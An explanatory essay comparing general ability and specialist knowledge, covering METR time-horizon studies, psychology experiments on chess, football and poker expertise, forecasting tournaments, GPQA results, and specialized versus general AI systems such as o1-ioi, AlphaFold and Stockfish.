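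Zhao objects that the curve can't show this, because a mixture of safer and riskier tasks produces the same slow fall. METR's data suggest that tasks differ a lot. In 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result, whereas Nguyen and Fithian calculate that the figure would be about 60% if each attempt were a matter of independent chance. At its 50% horizon, a model solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

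Repeated attempts can help separate the two explanations. If the risk per minute is constant within a task, succeeding four times in a row is as likely as succeeding once on a task four times as long with the same risk per minute. The horizon for four straight successes should then be a quarter of the horizon for one. Zhao cites fits to METR's data in which it is shorter by a factor of only about 2.4. Taken at face value, this means the risk per minute rises during a task, the reverse of what Ord concluded.

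But long tasks may be riskier from the start. Zhao gave two open-weight reasoning models a short and a long version of the same problems and compared their accuracy on the steps both versions shared. In all four experiments, the models did worse on those first steps when the task had twice as many steps. Much of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists of data in the prompt. At least for these models, the first hour of a two-hour task is therefore riskier than a one-hour task on its own, and results recorded only at the end of a task can't show when the risk arose.

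### People and AI given more hours

In METR's RE-Bench (2024), a set of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, human experts overtook AI agents as the time allowed increased. With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with a total of 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, which helped most when time was short, but the experts gained more from additional time.

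AI has since caught up over much longer periods. METR found that models usually match or beat its human testers, and OpenAI won the 2026 AtCoder heuristic final. Psyho guessed how many extra days people would have needed in that final. This doesn't show whether people would still overtake AI, because the guess is about extra time for people only, while in RE-Bench both sides had the same time.

Hamilton's fits allow an indirect comparison between people and AI models. For people, κ was about 0.37, well below the values for AI models, so people's success fell more gently as tasks got longer. If a person and an AI model both succeeded half the time on ten-hour tasks, the fitted curves would put the person's success rate at 74% on one-hour tasks and the model's between 84% and 92%. On hundred-hour tasks, the person would succeed 20% of the time and the model at most 6%. AI would therefore be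 ahead on short tasks and people ahead on long ones. However, the hundred-hour figures extend the curves far beyond the length of METR's older tasks. Zhao's objection also applies, because people's success could fall slowly if the tasks suit some engineers and not others.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) instead used time to measure the gap between two AI models. In this pilot, people had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model, with help from a randomly assigned model, either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. This measure is easy to interpret, but it depends on the people as well as the models.

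### Long routine tasks and short insights

A task's length can be a poor measure of its difficulty, as with the million-move Towers of Hanoi puzzle that a small model solved by voting. A person making one move per second would need about 36 eight-hour days to finish it, though every move follows from a simple rule. Contest problems that depend on an unfamiliar insight can have very short solutions that few people find.

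METR's method partly hides this second kind of difficulty, because it averages only the times of successful attempts. A puzzle that half the engineers solve in ten minutes and the other half never solve counts as a ten-minute task. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

The gap between two reasoners also depends on how much of the work is routine and how much requires insight. If one is faster and more careful but has no better ideas, it will pull ahead on long routine tasks but not on short puzzles. Summarizing each reasoner's ability with a single time horizon would then exaggerate the faster one's advantage on the puzzles.

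Task length is a good measure of difficulty for METR's software tasks overall, apart from the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. But Nguyen and Fithian mention studies of video understanding and of a broad range of paid work in which how long humans took was a poor guide to AI success. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

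Even research inside AI companies may differ from the benchmark. Naam (2026) estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that at an 80% success rate, METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observes in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the METR-style figures from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the exact ratios are doubtful. The choice of curve can't explain the gap, because METR's alternatives would lengthen the 80% horizons and make the gap larger. Real projects are messier than automatically scored tasks, and success at them may depend on things the benchmark leaves out.

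The human times also depend on what the person already knows. METR describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor with little or no knowledge of the project could finish in two hours. Someone who had worked on the same code for years might need much less time.

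## Experiments on whether knowledge makes up for ability

In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed that a chess master's ability to rebuild a position from memory after a brief look depends mostly on knowledge of chess rather than an exceptional mind. They gave a master, a club player and a beginner five seconds to look at positions with about 25 pieces. When the positions came from real games, the master put about 16 pieces back correctly and the beginner about 4. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the beginner.

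### Chunks

Chase and Simon concluded that experts remember familiar groups of pieces, called chunks. A master sees a castled king, the rook beside it and the three pawns in front as one pattern, while a beginner sees five separate pieces. If both can hold four items in mind and each of the master's items contains four pieces, the master remembers 16 pieces and the beginner 4. *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) describes a later version of the theory, in which the most familiar chunks grow into templates. An expert can quickly fill a template's slots with details that vary from game to game and store the result in long-term memory.

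Researchers have since found the same pattern in music, sport, chemistry and taxi driving. In *Mathematical expertise*, Meier, Gross and colleagues (2023) gave 115 mathematicians and 109 people of similar age and education 20 seconds to memorize mathematical material. The mathematicians remembered more when the material was in a meaningful order, such as three successive rows of Pascal's triangle. They were also more creative in mathematics, but not in tasks such as thinking of unusual uses for a tin can.

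Chunks don't by themselves make general memory capacity less important. Someone who can hold five items instead of four remembers one more piece as a beginner, but four more as a master whose chunks contain four pieces each. The success ratio is 1.25 in both cases. Compensation, in which the effect of ability shrinks as knowledge grows, requires something more. Templates might let experts avoid relying on short-term memory, or the task might be so easy for experts that they all reach the ceiling.

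### Football knowledge and aptitude in children

In 1978, the psychologist Michelene Chi found that children who were good at chess remembered chess positions better than adults who weren't. Knowledge can therefore outweigh an adult's general advantage over a child. But most early studies of experts tested students and professors, nearly all of them able people, so these studies couldn't show whether knowledge also outweighs differences in ability among people of the same age.

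Schneider, Körkel and Weinert (1989), in *Domain-Specific Knowledge and Memory Performance*, tested whether knowledge makes up for ability by using a story about a football match with German schoolchildren. They used a 13-question football quiz to divide the children into experts and novices, and a verbal ability test to divide them into higher and lower aptitude groups. In the second of two experiments, 185 children retold the story as fully as they could. The table gives the average number of ideas they recalled, out of 36.

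| Group | Third grade | Fifth grade | Seventh grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, higher aptitude | 13.9 | 16.4 | 19.0 |
| Experts, lower aptitude | 13.6 | 17.5 | 19.8 |
| Novices, higher aptitude | 9.4 | 10.9 | 13.1 |
| Novices, lower aptitude | 9.1 | 10.4 | 13.5 |

Third-grade football experts recalled as much as seventh-grade novices, so knowing about football made up for about four years of school. Aptitude made almost no difference, typically explaining 1% to 3% of the variation on each measure, while football knowledge usually explained more than 25%.

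Studies of how well people recall passages about baseball gave similar results. In 1987 the psychologist C. H. Walker found that adults with low aptitude who knew baseball well recalled more of a passage about it than adults with high aptitude who didn't. Experts of high and low aptitude recalled similar amounts of the important information. A year later, Donna Recht and Lauren Leslie found the same for good and poor readers in the seventh and eighth grades. Good readers who knew little about baseball remembered no more of a baseball passage than poor readers who knew equally little.

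In these cases, knowledge clearly made up for lower ability in the everyday sense. But in the football experiment there was no compensation in the technical sense, because aptitude hardly mattered among the novices either, so there was little gap for knowledge to shrink. Schneider and colleagues had deliberately chosen a story that even third-graders could read easily. They suspected that general ability would matter more with a harder text or less knowledge, and cited an earlier study in which able children learned much more from a passage about robots. There was a hint of this in their own first experiment, with 576 children. Seventh-graders with higher aptitude were better at noticing contradictions in the story, such as a player who is first fast and later slow, and this did not always require football knowledge.

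Ability affected recall again when the memory task was harder. Schneider and Bjorklund (1992), in *Expertise, Aptitude, and Strategic Remembering*, gave 225 children 20 football pictures to arrange in any way that would help them remember. Sorting the pictures into groups, such as players and equipment, is a useful strategy that children of this age are still learning. The table shows the share of pictures they recalled.

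| Group | Higher IQ | Lower IQ | Point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-grade experts | 53% | 41% | 12 |
| Second-grade novices | 44% | 31% | 13 |
| Fourth-grade experts | 76% | 63% | 13 |
| Fourth-grade novices | 62% | 51% | 11 |

Experts with lower IQs did about as well as novices with higher IQs. But the gap between higher and lower IQ was almost the same among experts as among novices, which supports the view that knowledge and IQ have independent effects. People only had to answer five of ten questions about football correctly to count as experts, and much deeper knowledge might have a different effect.

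### Reasoning at the racetrack

The best-known study of adults is *A Day at the Races* (Ceci and Liker, 1986), which reported that men who regularly bet on horses, some with low IQ scores, picked winners by complex reasoning that combined many variables. The 14 experts had an average IQ of 100.8, and the 16 non-experts 99.3. The study became a classic example of sophisticated thinking that IQ tests don't predict.

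The sample was too small to support that conclusion. If IQ varied as much in these groups as it does in the population, the margin of error on the difference between their averages was about 11 points either way. Experts in general could have averaged ten points higher without the study showing it. *Domain-General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) also describes a reanalysis by Douglas Detterman and Kathleen Spry, in which the correlation between IQ and correctly choosing the top horse was 0.35 among experts and −0.25 among non-experts.

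The study included too few men to establish whether IQ and knowledge of racing reinforce each other. The figures fit that pattern, with IQ helping only people who already know racing well, but the 95% confidence interval for the experts runs from about −0.2 to 0.7, and the difference between the two groups could easily be chance. The study shows that people with ordinary IQs can learn to reason in complicated ways about a subject they know, but it provides almost no evidence on whether higher IQs would have helped them.

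### The claim that expertise bypasses general limits

The psychologist Anders Ericsson proposed a theory of how knowledge could remove the effect of ability. In one of his early experiments, a college student practised memorizing random digits for more than 200 hours and increased the number he could recall from 7 to 79. He grouped the digits into meaningful patterns, many of them running times, and retrieved them from long-term memory. When the researchers switched to letters, his memory span returned to an ordinary level.

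Ericsson and Neil Charness later wrote that experts can acquire skills that "circumvent basic limits of working memory capacity". If so, working memory should affect novices' performance but have little or no effect on experts'. Ericsson also claimed more broadly that differences in deliberate practice, meaning structured work aimed at getting better, largely account for differences in final skill.

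Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, argue that the evidence contradicts the broader claim. In 88 studies, deliberate practice explained 24% of the variation in performance in games, 23% in music, 20% in sports, 5% in education and 1% in professions. Ericsson objected that 87 of the 88 studies didn't measure deliberate practice as he defined it. This objection is weak because he had previously cited many of them, including some of his own, to support his theory. However, general ability doesn't account for all the remaining variation. Some of it comes from errors in people's memories of how much they practised, and some probably comes from better teaching or an earlier start.

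Only the narrower claim about working memory predicts that knowledge makes up for ability. *The role of working memory capacity in soccer tactical decision making* (Glavaš, Pandžić and Domijan, 2023) summarizes earlier tests, many by David Hambrick and his colleagues, and adds a new one.

| Task | Effect of ability as knowledge or skill grows |
|---|---|
| Remembering a baseball broadcast | About the same, or larger |
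| Following a spaceship game modelled on baseball | About the same |
| Sight-reading piano music | About the same |
| Evaluating poker hands and related skills | About the same |
| Choosing the best move in football | About the same |
| Mapping bedrock | Smaller |
| Keeping track of a flight | Smaller |

The studies measured spatial ability for bedrock mapping and working memory capacity for the other tasks. The entry for baseball broadcasts has two answers because researchers disagree about how to interpret that study, by Hambrick and the psychologist Randall Engle. Glavaš and colleagues count it as evidence for independent effects, while others see some support for mutual reinforcement, and neither interpretation supports Ericsson's view.

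Knowledge or practice had a larger effect than working memory in the tests with comparable figures. Practice explained 45% of the variation in pianists' sight-reading, and working memory another 7.4%. Among 155 students who played poker, knowledge of the game explained about 36% of the variation in several poker skills, and working memory another 7%. A pianist with a small working memory could therefore make up for it with practice, but would still tend to sight-read worse than an equally practised pianist with a larger one.

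Glavaş's team had 127 professional, amateur and recreational footballers watch short clips of real matches and choose between two options for the player with the ball. Professionals took 595 milliseconds on average, amateurs 658 and recreational players 757. Players with more working memory also decided faster, and this effect was about the same at all three levels. When recorded words distracted the players, those with more working memory were also more accurate. Depending on the measure, the results were 7 to 18 times as likely under a model with no interaction between working memory and playing level as under one with an interaction. This is stronger evidence against an interaction than a non-significant result would be, because a small study can easily miss a modest interaction.

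The results may be mixed because a bedrock map stays still, giving geologists time to match what they see to patterns they know, while footballers and sight-reading pianists constantly face new information and have to keep using working memory. Hambrick and his colleagues proposed this explanation after finding that knowledge made up for ability in mapping, so it needs a separate test, such as showing the same experts the same material at different speeds.

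### General and specific abilities in childhood

Larger samples make interactions easier to detect. *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* (Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey, 2025) analysed the scores of 17,979 American children tested up to seven times between the start of kindergarten and the end of fifth grade. A statistical model split each child's results into a general ability and a specific ability in mathematics, reading, science, working memory or switching between rules, then estimated how the two combined.

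Of 34 estimates, 23 indicated compensation, 6 indicated mutual reinforcement and 5 were not clearly different from zero. Compensation appeared at every age in reading, science and switching between rules. In mathematics, general and specific ability reinforced each other until first grade, and compensation appeared only from third grade on. Working memory showed no compensation at any age.

The effects were small. For a fifth-grader with average specific ability in mathematics, each additional standard deviation of general ability went with a score about 0.84 standard deviations higher. For a child whose specific ability was one standard deviation above average, the figure was about 0.73. General ability therefore still mattered a great deal for children who were especially good at mathematics for their general level.

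The scale of the tests may explain part of this compensation. In 26 of the 34 estimates, extra general ability also raised scores less among children who already had a lot of it. A scale that squeezes high scores together would produce both this pattern and the compensation. A rough calculation from the published estimates suggests that such squeezing could account for all of the compensation in fifth-grade mathematics, but only about a third in third-grade science. "Specific ability" here also means the part of the scores on one repeated test that the general factor doesn't explain, which is not the same as knowledge. The study is good evidence that compensation occurs in some school subjects, but weaker evidence of its cause.

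### Chess specialists and familiar solutions

Specialized knowledge can be much narrower than a whole subject such as mathematics or chess. Chess players usually specialize in a few openings, the standard sequences of first moves, and learn the positions that follow. *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2009) compared players of similar strength who specialized in different openings. Players remembered positions and solved problems from their own openings about as well as players one standard deviation stronger did with openings outside their speciality.

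One standard deviation is about 200 rating points, and a player with a lead of that size has an expected score of 0.76. The players also looked further ahead, along fewer lines, in familiar positions than in unfamiliar ones. This fits the mathematics of search, in which considering fewer options allows greater depth.

The same researchers had found in a 2008 study that familiar knowledge can also be a hindrance. They asked players for the quickest win in a position with two solutions, a famous five-move checkmate that most players learn as children and a less familiar three-move checkmate. In a second version, they moved one piece so that only the shorter solution worked. The strongest players saw the first version, the weakest saw the second, and experts who had missed the shorter solution saw both.

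| Players | Average rating | Found the short solution, famous one available | Found it, famous one blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 2554 | 100% | not tested |
| International masters | 2443 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 2305 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 2129 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 1895 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1677 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 1506 | not tested | 0% |

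With the famous solution available, international masters did about as well as Class A players did without it, and masters did about as well as Class B players. The distraction therefore lowered these experts' performance by about three standard deviations, or 600 rating points. All the players kept looking for a shorter solution, and those who failed to find one searched for about as long as those who succeeded. Bilalić and colleagues found a drop of similar size in a second experiment with four more typical problems.

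The groups had only 6 to 11 players each, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain. The loss still surprised other experts. Twelve strong players who saw both solutions guessed that 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one, but none did.

Novices did not beat experts on the original problem. When the researchers gave it to players weaker than candidate masters, all of them failed. The distraction widened the gap between the best players and ordinary experts. Each 100 rating points multiplied the odds of finding the short solution by 3.7, whereas the same lead multiplies the expected-score odds in a game by 1.8. In the second experiment, each 100 points multiplied the odds of finding the solution by only 1.8, so the larger gap may depend on a famous distraction.

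A third experiment tested twelve chess players on an opening they specialized in. They knew that a certain plan normally works in this opening but fails when a bishop stands on a different square. Bilalić and colleagues showed them a position where the bishop was on that square but other changes made the plan good again. Four of the five grandmasters found the plan. All seven weaker players considered it but rejected it for a reason that no longer applied.

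### Intelligence and chess skill

These players all had years of experience, but general intelligence might still separate them. A meta-analysis of 19 studies by Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.22 between cognitive ability and chess skill. The correlation for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, was 0.33 among unranked players and only 0.10 among ranked ones.

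This apparent compensation could instead reflect age. Hambrick and colleagues point out in their 2019 review that nearly all the unranked players were young and nearly all the ranked ones were adults. The measure of skill also differed, with chess tests used for unranked players and Elo ratings for ranked ones. Among individual studies of rated players, two with about 25 players each found correlations near zero, while one with 90 players found a correlation of 0.35, with a confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.52.

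Selection alone could explain why intelligence correlates less with skill among stronger players. Suppose fluid intelligence has a correlation of 0.33 with chess skill among everyone who plays, and helps every player equally. The correlation would be only 0.14 among the best 10% of players, and 0.11 among the best 1%. Less intelligent players must have more of something else, such as practice, to reach these groups, and players with neither are excluded. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet found an example of this among young chess players in 2007. In the strongest subgroup, the more intelligent children weren't better at chess, apparently because they had practised less.

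So a low correlation among experts is poor evidence that intelligence has stopped mattering to them, just as it is among qualified job applicants. But selection may not have caused the drop in the meta-analysis, since ranked players vary widely in strength.

Selection also makes it hard to interpret comparisons with people who don't play. Chess players score higher on cognitive tests than non-players on average, but this may be because able people are more likely to start playing or less likely to give up, or because chess improves the scores. Two small studies of elite Korean Go players found average IQs of about 93, some eight points below the comparison groups. The Go players had a year less education on average, which may account for part of the difference.

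The best comparison between levels of skill comes from a larger study of Go, which used 1990s data from 263 players. The correlation between fluid intelligence and choosing good moves was 0.21 among beginners, 0.33 among intermediate players, 0.27 among experts and 0.18 among professionals. These figures aren't significantly different from one another, and the figure for professionals comes from only 20 people. Yet fluid intelligence had no clear correlation with the players' official ranks. Hambrick and colleagues suggest this is because the test positions were new to everyone, while in real games a skilled player can steer towards familiar ones. If they are right, intelligence helps experts mainly in situations their knowledge doesn't cover.

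### Performance now and speed of learning

Even if performance depended only on knowledge, ability could still matter by helping people learn faster. If one person learned twice as fast as another, they would be well ahead after each had practised for 1,000 hours. Comparing the two after equal practice would show a large effect of ability, but comparing them when they had equal knowledge would show none.

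The football and poker studies measured knowledge, so their estimates of ability's effect exclude any advantage that abler people gained by learning more. The sight-reading study measured hours of practice instead, so part of the 7.4% attributed to working memory may come from faster learning. If so, working memory affected the pianists' playing during the test less than the figure suggests.

People differ in how much practice they need. In a study of 90 members of a chess club in Buenos Aires, those who reached master level reported between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of practice before doing so. At 20 hours a week, that is about 3 to 23 years. Hambrick and colleagues use this range to argue that factors other than practice must matter, though the study doesn't show how much of the variation comes from general ability.

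Two studies link ability more directly to how much people gain from practice. In 2019 Nemanja Vaci and colleagues followed chess players through their careers and found that more intelligent players gained more from the same amount of practice. They improved faster, reached a higher peak and kept more of their skill in old age. In *Gene-environment interaction in expertise acquisition* (2024), Wesseldijk, Mosing and Ullén found that the effect of practice on musical expertise varied with people's genetic scores for cognitive performance.

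In the chess result, intelligence and practice reinforce each other over a career, but knowledge can still make up for lower intelligence on a given day. A more intelligent player who practises for ten years may end up far ahead, mostly because of the extra patterns they have learned. Two players who have learned the same patterns may differ little in familiar positions, even if one is more intelligent.

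Speed of learning matters most when old knowledge stops applying. In *A day at the stock market*, a follow-up to the racetrack study, Ceci and his colleagues found that racegoers didn't apply their reasoning to a similar problem about shares until someone pointed out the similarity. When Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg changed the rules of bridge, deep changes to the game's structure disrupted experts more than novices, but the experts still played better.

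## General ability against specialist knowledge in forecasting and AI

Most experiments on expertise test people on what they already know, but outside the laboratory an able person can look up what they don't know. In 2023 David Rein and his colleagues tested how much this helps, using GPQA, a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions to be "Google-proof", meaning that a web search would not be enough to answer them.

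### Half an hour with the web

Two groups of people tried the questions. The specialists held or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field. The outsiders were highly skilled in a different field, could use the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the scores below. The last column estimates how many questions each group could actually answer, assuming it guessed at random on the rest.

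| Who answered | Score | Share really answered |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 0% |
| Outsiders with the web | 34% | 12% |
| GPT-4, in 2023 | 39% | 19% |
| Specialists | 65% | 53% |
| Specialists, leaving out mistakes they later recognized | 74% | 65% |

Even if the outsiders would have been guessing without it, half an hour of searching added only nine points. Effort was a poor substitute for knowledge here, but the question writers had designed the questions to make it so. The result therefore shows that such questions exist, but not how common they are. Half an hour is also very little time. A good physicist with three months and a textbook would presumably do much better on the chemistry questions, but would have learned some chemistry by then.

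AI models now get nearly all of GPQA's hardest questions right. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 96.3% on Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that specialists got right and most outsiders got wrong. It compares this with human scores of 65% for specialists and 34% for outsiders, but those come from the full set of questions. The way Diamond's questions were selected raises specialists' scores on it and lowers outsiders', so the models' lead over specialists is probably smaller than 31 points.

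The models improved quickly. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists GPT-3.5 at 31%, o1 at 73%, o3 at 84% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 95%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that models outscored the specialists within about a year of the test's publication. By September 2026, Vals AI had stopped running the test on new models, and Artificial Analysis (2026) had dropped it from its main index because it no longer separated the best models.

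Vals AI's list also provides a rough test of effort against knowledge in AI, because ten models appear in two versions, one that reasons at length before answering and one that doesn't. Reasoning raised the score in nine of the ten pairs, typically by about 6 points, though by 23 for Grok 4 Fast. It lowered the score of the tenth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, by 5. For most of these models, the gain from reasoning is small compared with the 65-point gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

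### Forecasters and subject experts

People most often say that able generalists beat specialists in the field of forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting predictions from 284 people who commented on politics and economics for a living. He reported in 2005 that they predicted events in their own specialties hardly better than events outside them. His Good Judgment Project then recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Tetlock called the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) points out that the name suggests a separate kind of person, although every group of forecasters has a top 2%.

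In a forecasting tournament, an algorithm combined the forecasts of several dozen superforecasters with those of thousands of ordinary volunteers. The combined forecasts were about 30% more accurate than a prediction market in which intelligence analysts with access to secret information traded. This result is best known as superforecasters beating the analysts by 30%, but much of the difference seems to come from a better way of combining forecasts. When the volunteers also used a market, their lead over the analysts was small.

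The analysts were also a poor stand-in for subject experts, because the tournament's questions covered the whole world and a specialist on one region had to forecast many others. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Yagudin, 2022) separates several claims that people conflate. It accepts that teams of good forecasters beat large crowds and simple statistical rules. The tournament is weak evidence for the different claim that these teams beat experts on the experts' own subjects.

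AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the project's best forecasters scored higher on both intelligence and political knowledge than the other volunteers, who were already well above average. The best forecasters were also more open-minded, spent longer on each question and revised their forecasts more often. Training and teamwork helped as well. A model that combined these factors had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, which leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. Because the best forecasters had more of both intelligence and knowledge, the project did not test one against the other.

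Forecasts of AI progress are an exception to the rule that generalists predict better than specialists. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of events. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. They have a motive to exaggerate, but they also see unreleased models, and this private information seems to have mattered more in this period.

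Expertise did not guarantee accurate forecasts either. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, and their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Todd admits to misjudging progress on benchmark scales. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, because the odds of success roughly double in both cases, but it is easy to see the first as a gain of only two points.

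All of these forecasts depended on how fast AI would improve, so they are closer to one test than to a dozen. If progress had slowed in 2025, the superforecasters would have looked right. Still, there is a good reason for experts to do better on this subject than on foreign politics. Generalist forecasters rely on how often similar things have happened before, which is a bad guide when the trend has just steepened and only people close to the work have noticed.

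### Professional forecasters and AI systems

Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the AI team's average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
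| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is almost no evidence that either team was better. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 94% of the time. The individual rankings are stronger evidence for people, since professionals took the top four places. If ten people and ten bots were equally skilled and their luck was independent, people would take all four about 4% of the time. But many bots run on the same few models and tend to be wrong together, which makes that result more likely than 4%.

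Other comparisons suggest that AI models and top human forecasters are nearly equal. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), where he noted that bots held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup, an open contest.

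Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disagrees. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that AI systems anchored to market prices will move whenever the market moves, while a good forecaster sometimes ignores the news. It adds that AI has not equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits the sample is small. The objection about markets is fair, because a bot that copies a good market price will score well without any analysis of its own and will be of little use where no market exists. Good Judgment also cites the professionals' large leads on Metaculus, but the 2026 results no longer show a large lead.

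Knowing a subject and predicting it may be separate skills for AI, as they were for Tetlock's commentators. *GPQA*-style questions have settled answers, unlike forecasting questions. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that strength in scientific reasoning is an unreliable sign of strength in forecasting.

### Specialized AI systems and their general successors

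OpenAI provides the clearest comparison between a specialized and a general AI system. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), it trained its general reasoning model o1 further on programming problems and added a hand-designed method for choosing which programs to submit. This system, o1-ioi, wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. It grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups and submitted the most promising programs, up to the limit of 50. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports how much each addition raised the system's Codeforces rating.

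| System | Rating | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | |
| With extra training on programming | 1807 | 134 |
| Also discarding programs that failed the public tests | 2092 | 285 |
| With the full selection method (o1-ioi) | 2214 | 122 |
| o3, without any of the hand-built method | 2724 | 510 |

Specializing o1 for programming contests raised its Codeforces rating by 541 points, and three quarters of that gain came from the method for selecting which programs to submit. The next general model, o3, improved on the specialized model, o1-ioi, by almost as much. On the IOI problems, o1-ioi scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem, while o3 scored 395.64, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. o3 had learned to do part of the hand-built selection method's work itself, often writing a slow but simple program to check the answers of a faster one.

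o3 still isn't a pure case of general ability beating specialization. It had much more training than o1, the version tested on the IOI also had newer data, and OpenAI picked its submissions from 1,024 attempts per problem, though by the simple rule of taking those with the most computation behind them. What the comparison does show is that a stronger general model can overtake a weaker specialized one within months.

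Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) returned to hand-built search in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*. They generated many programs with gpt-oss-120b, a general model whose weights are public, then grouped and ranked them much as o1-ioi had. This was enough for a gold medal score on the 2025 IOI problems. Their company, Nvidia, also built the specialized system that outscored every student in 2026.

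In 2024, Google DeepMind's specialized systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver medal standard. Experts had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems needed days of computation. A year later, the more general Gemini Deep Think read the problems in ordinary language and scored 35 points within the contestants' time limit.

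General models overtook specialized ones in medicine and finance too. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a model adapted to medicine, scored 86.5% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam in May 2023. By November, Microsoft researchers had reached 90.2% with the general model GPT-4. They gave it worked examples similar to each question and combined several of its answers, so some of the specialization had moved from the model to the way people used it. Bloomberg trained its own model, BloombergGPT, on 363 billion tokens of financial text, including decades of its own archive. It scored 43% on a test of questions about company reports, compared with 76% for GPT-4, which was almost certainly trained with far more computing power.

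Specialized systems have kept their lead for years in chess and protein structure prediction, compared with months for o1-ioi. No general language model plays chess as well as Stockfish, and general models don't predict the shapes of proteins as accurately as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for that task.

### Why some specialized systems keep their lead

Chess suits specialized systems very well. The rules don't change, so what an engine learns stays valid. Every game ends in a clear result, and an engine can play millions of games against itself. Stockfish also has a built-in search method that examines millions of positions per second, while a language model may spend several seconds on one line of thought. A language model's broader knowledge doesn't make up for these advantages. Further specialization helps even within chess, as the networks trained for handicap games showed.

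AlphaFold had less feedback but very good data. Over decades, laboratories had measured the structures of well over 100,000 proteins and put them in a public database. A model trained on every biology paper learns a great deal about proteins, but papers seldom give the position of each atom. AlphaFold's design also suits the task, because it produces positions in space instead of words.

Private data help a model only if they contain something that the task requires and that other sources lack. This may explain why Bloomberg's private archive wasn't enough for its model to outperform general ones. To read a company report, a model mostly needs arithmetic, careful reading and ordinary accounting, which it can learn from public text. General training would not reveal a firm's own customer records or the results of its failed experiments, but the firm can often include these when it asks a general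 model a question, without training a new one.

How long specialist training keeps its advantage depends on how fast general models improve. At the recent pace of the Epoch Capabilities Index, training that adds five points in one field gives a lead of about four months, so a project that takes six months to build would be obsolete before it was finished. If general models gained only one point a year, the same lead would last five years.

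A specialized system's lead over general models can last longer if its specialized part can be moved to each new model. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes forecasting bots as mostly general models inside a scaffold, a program that gathers news, asks the model for several forecasts and combines them. A developer can keep the scaffold and replace the model, whereas the extra training in o1-ioi stayed with o1. Metaculus surveyed 39 bot developers after its autumn 2025 tournament and concluded that scaffolds make a much larger difference when everyone uses the best models. A model can't give any developer an advantage if they all use it.

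General and specialized systems can, in principle, work together. A general model with access to a computer can run Stockfish or AlphaFold and use the result, much as a doctor uses a blood test.

### Breadth and depth in one model

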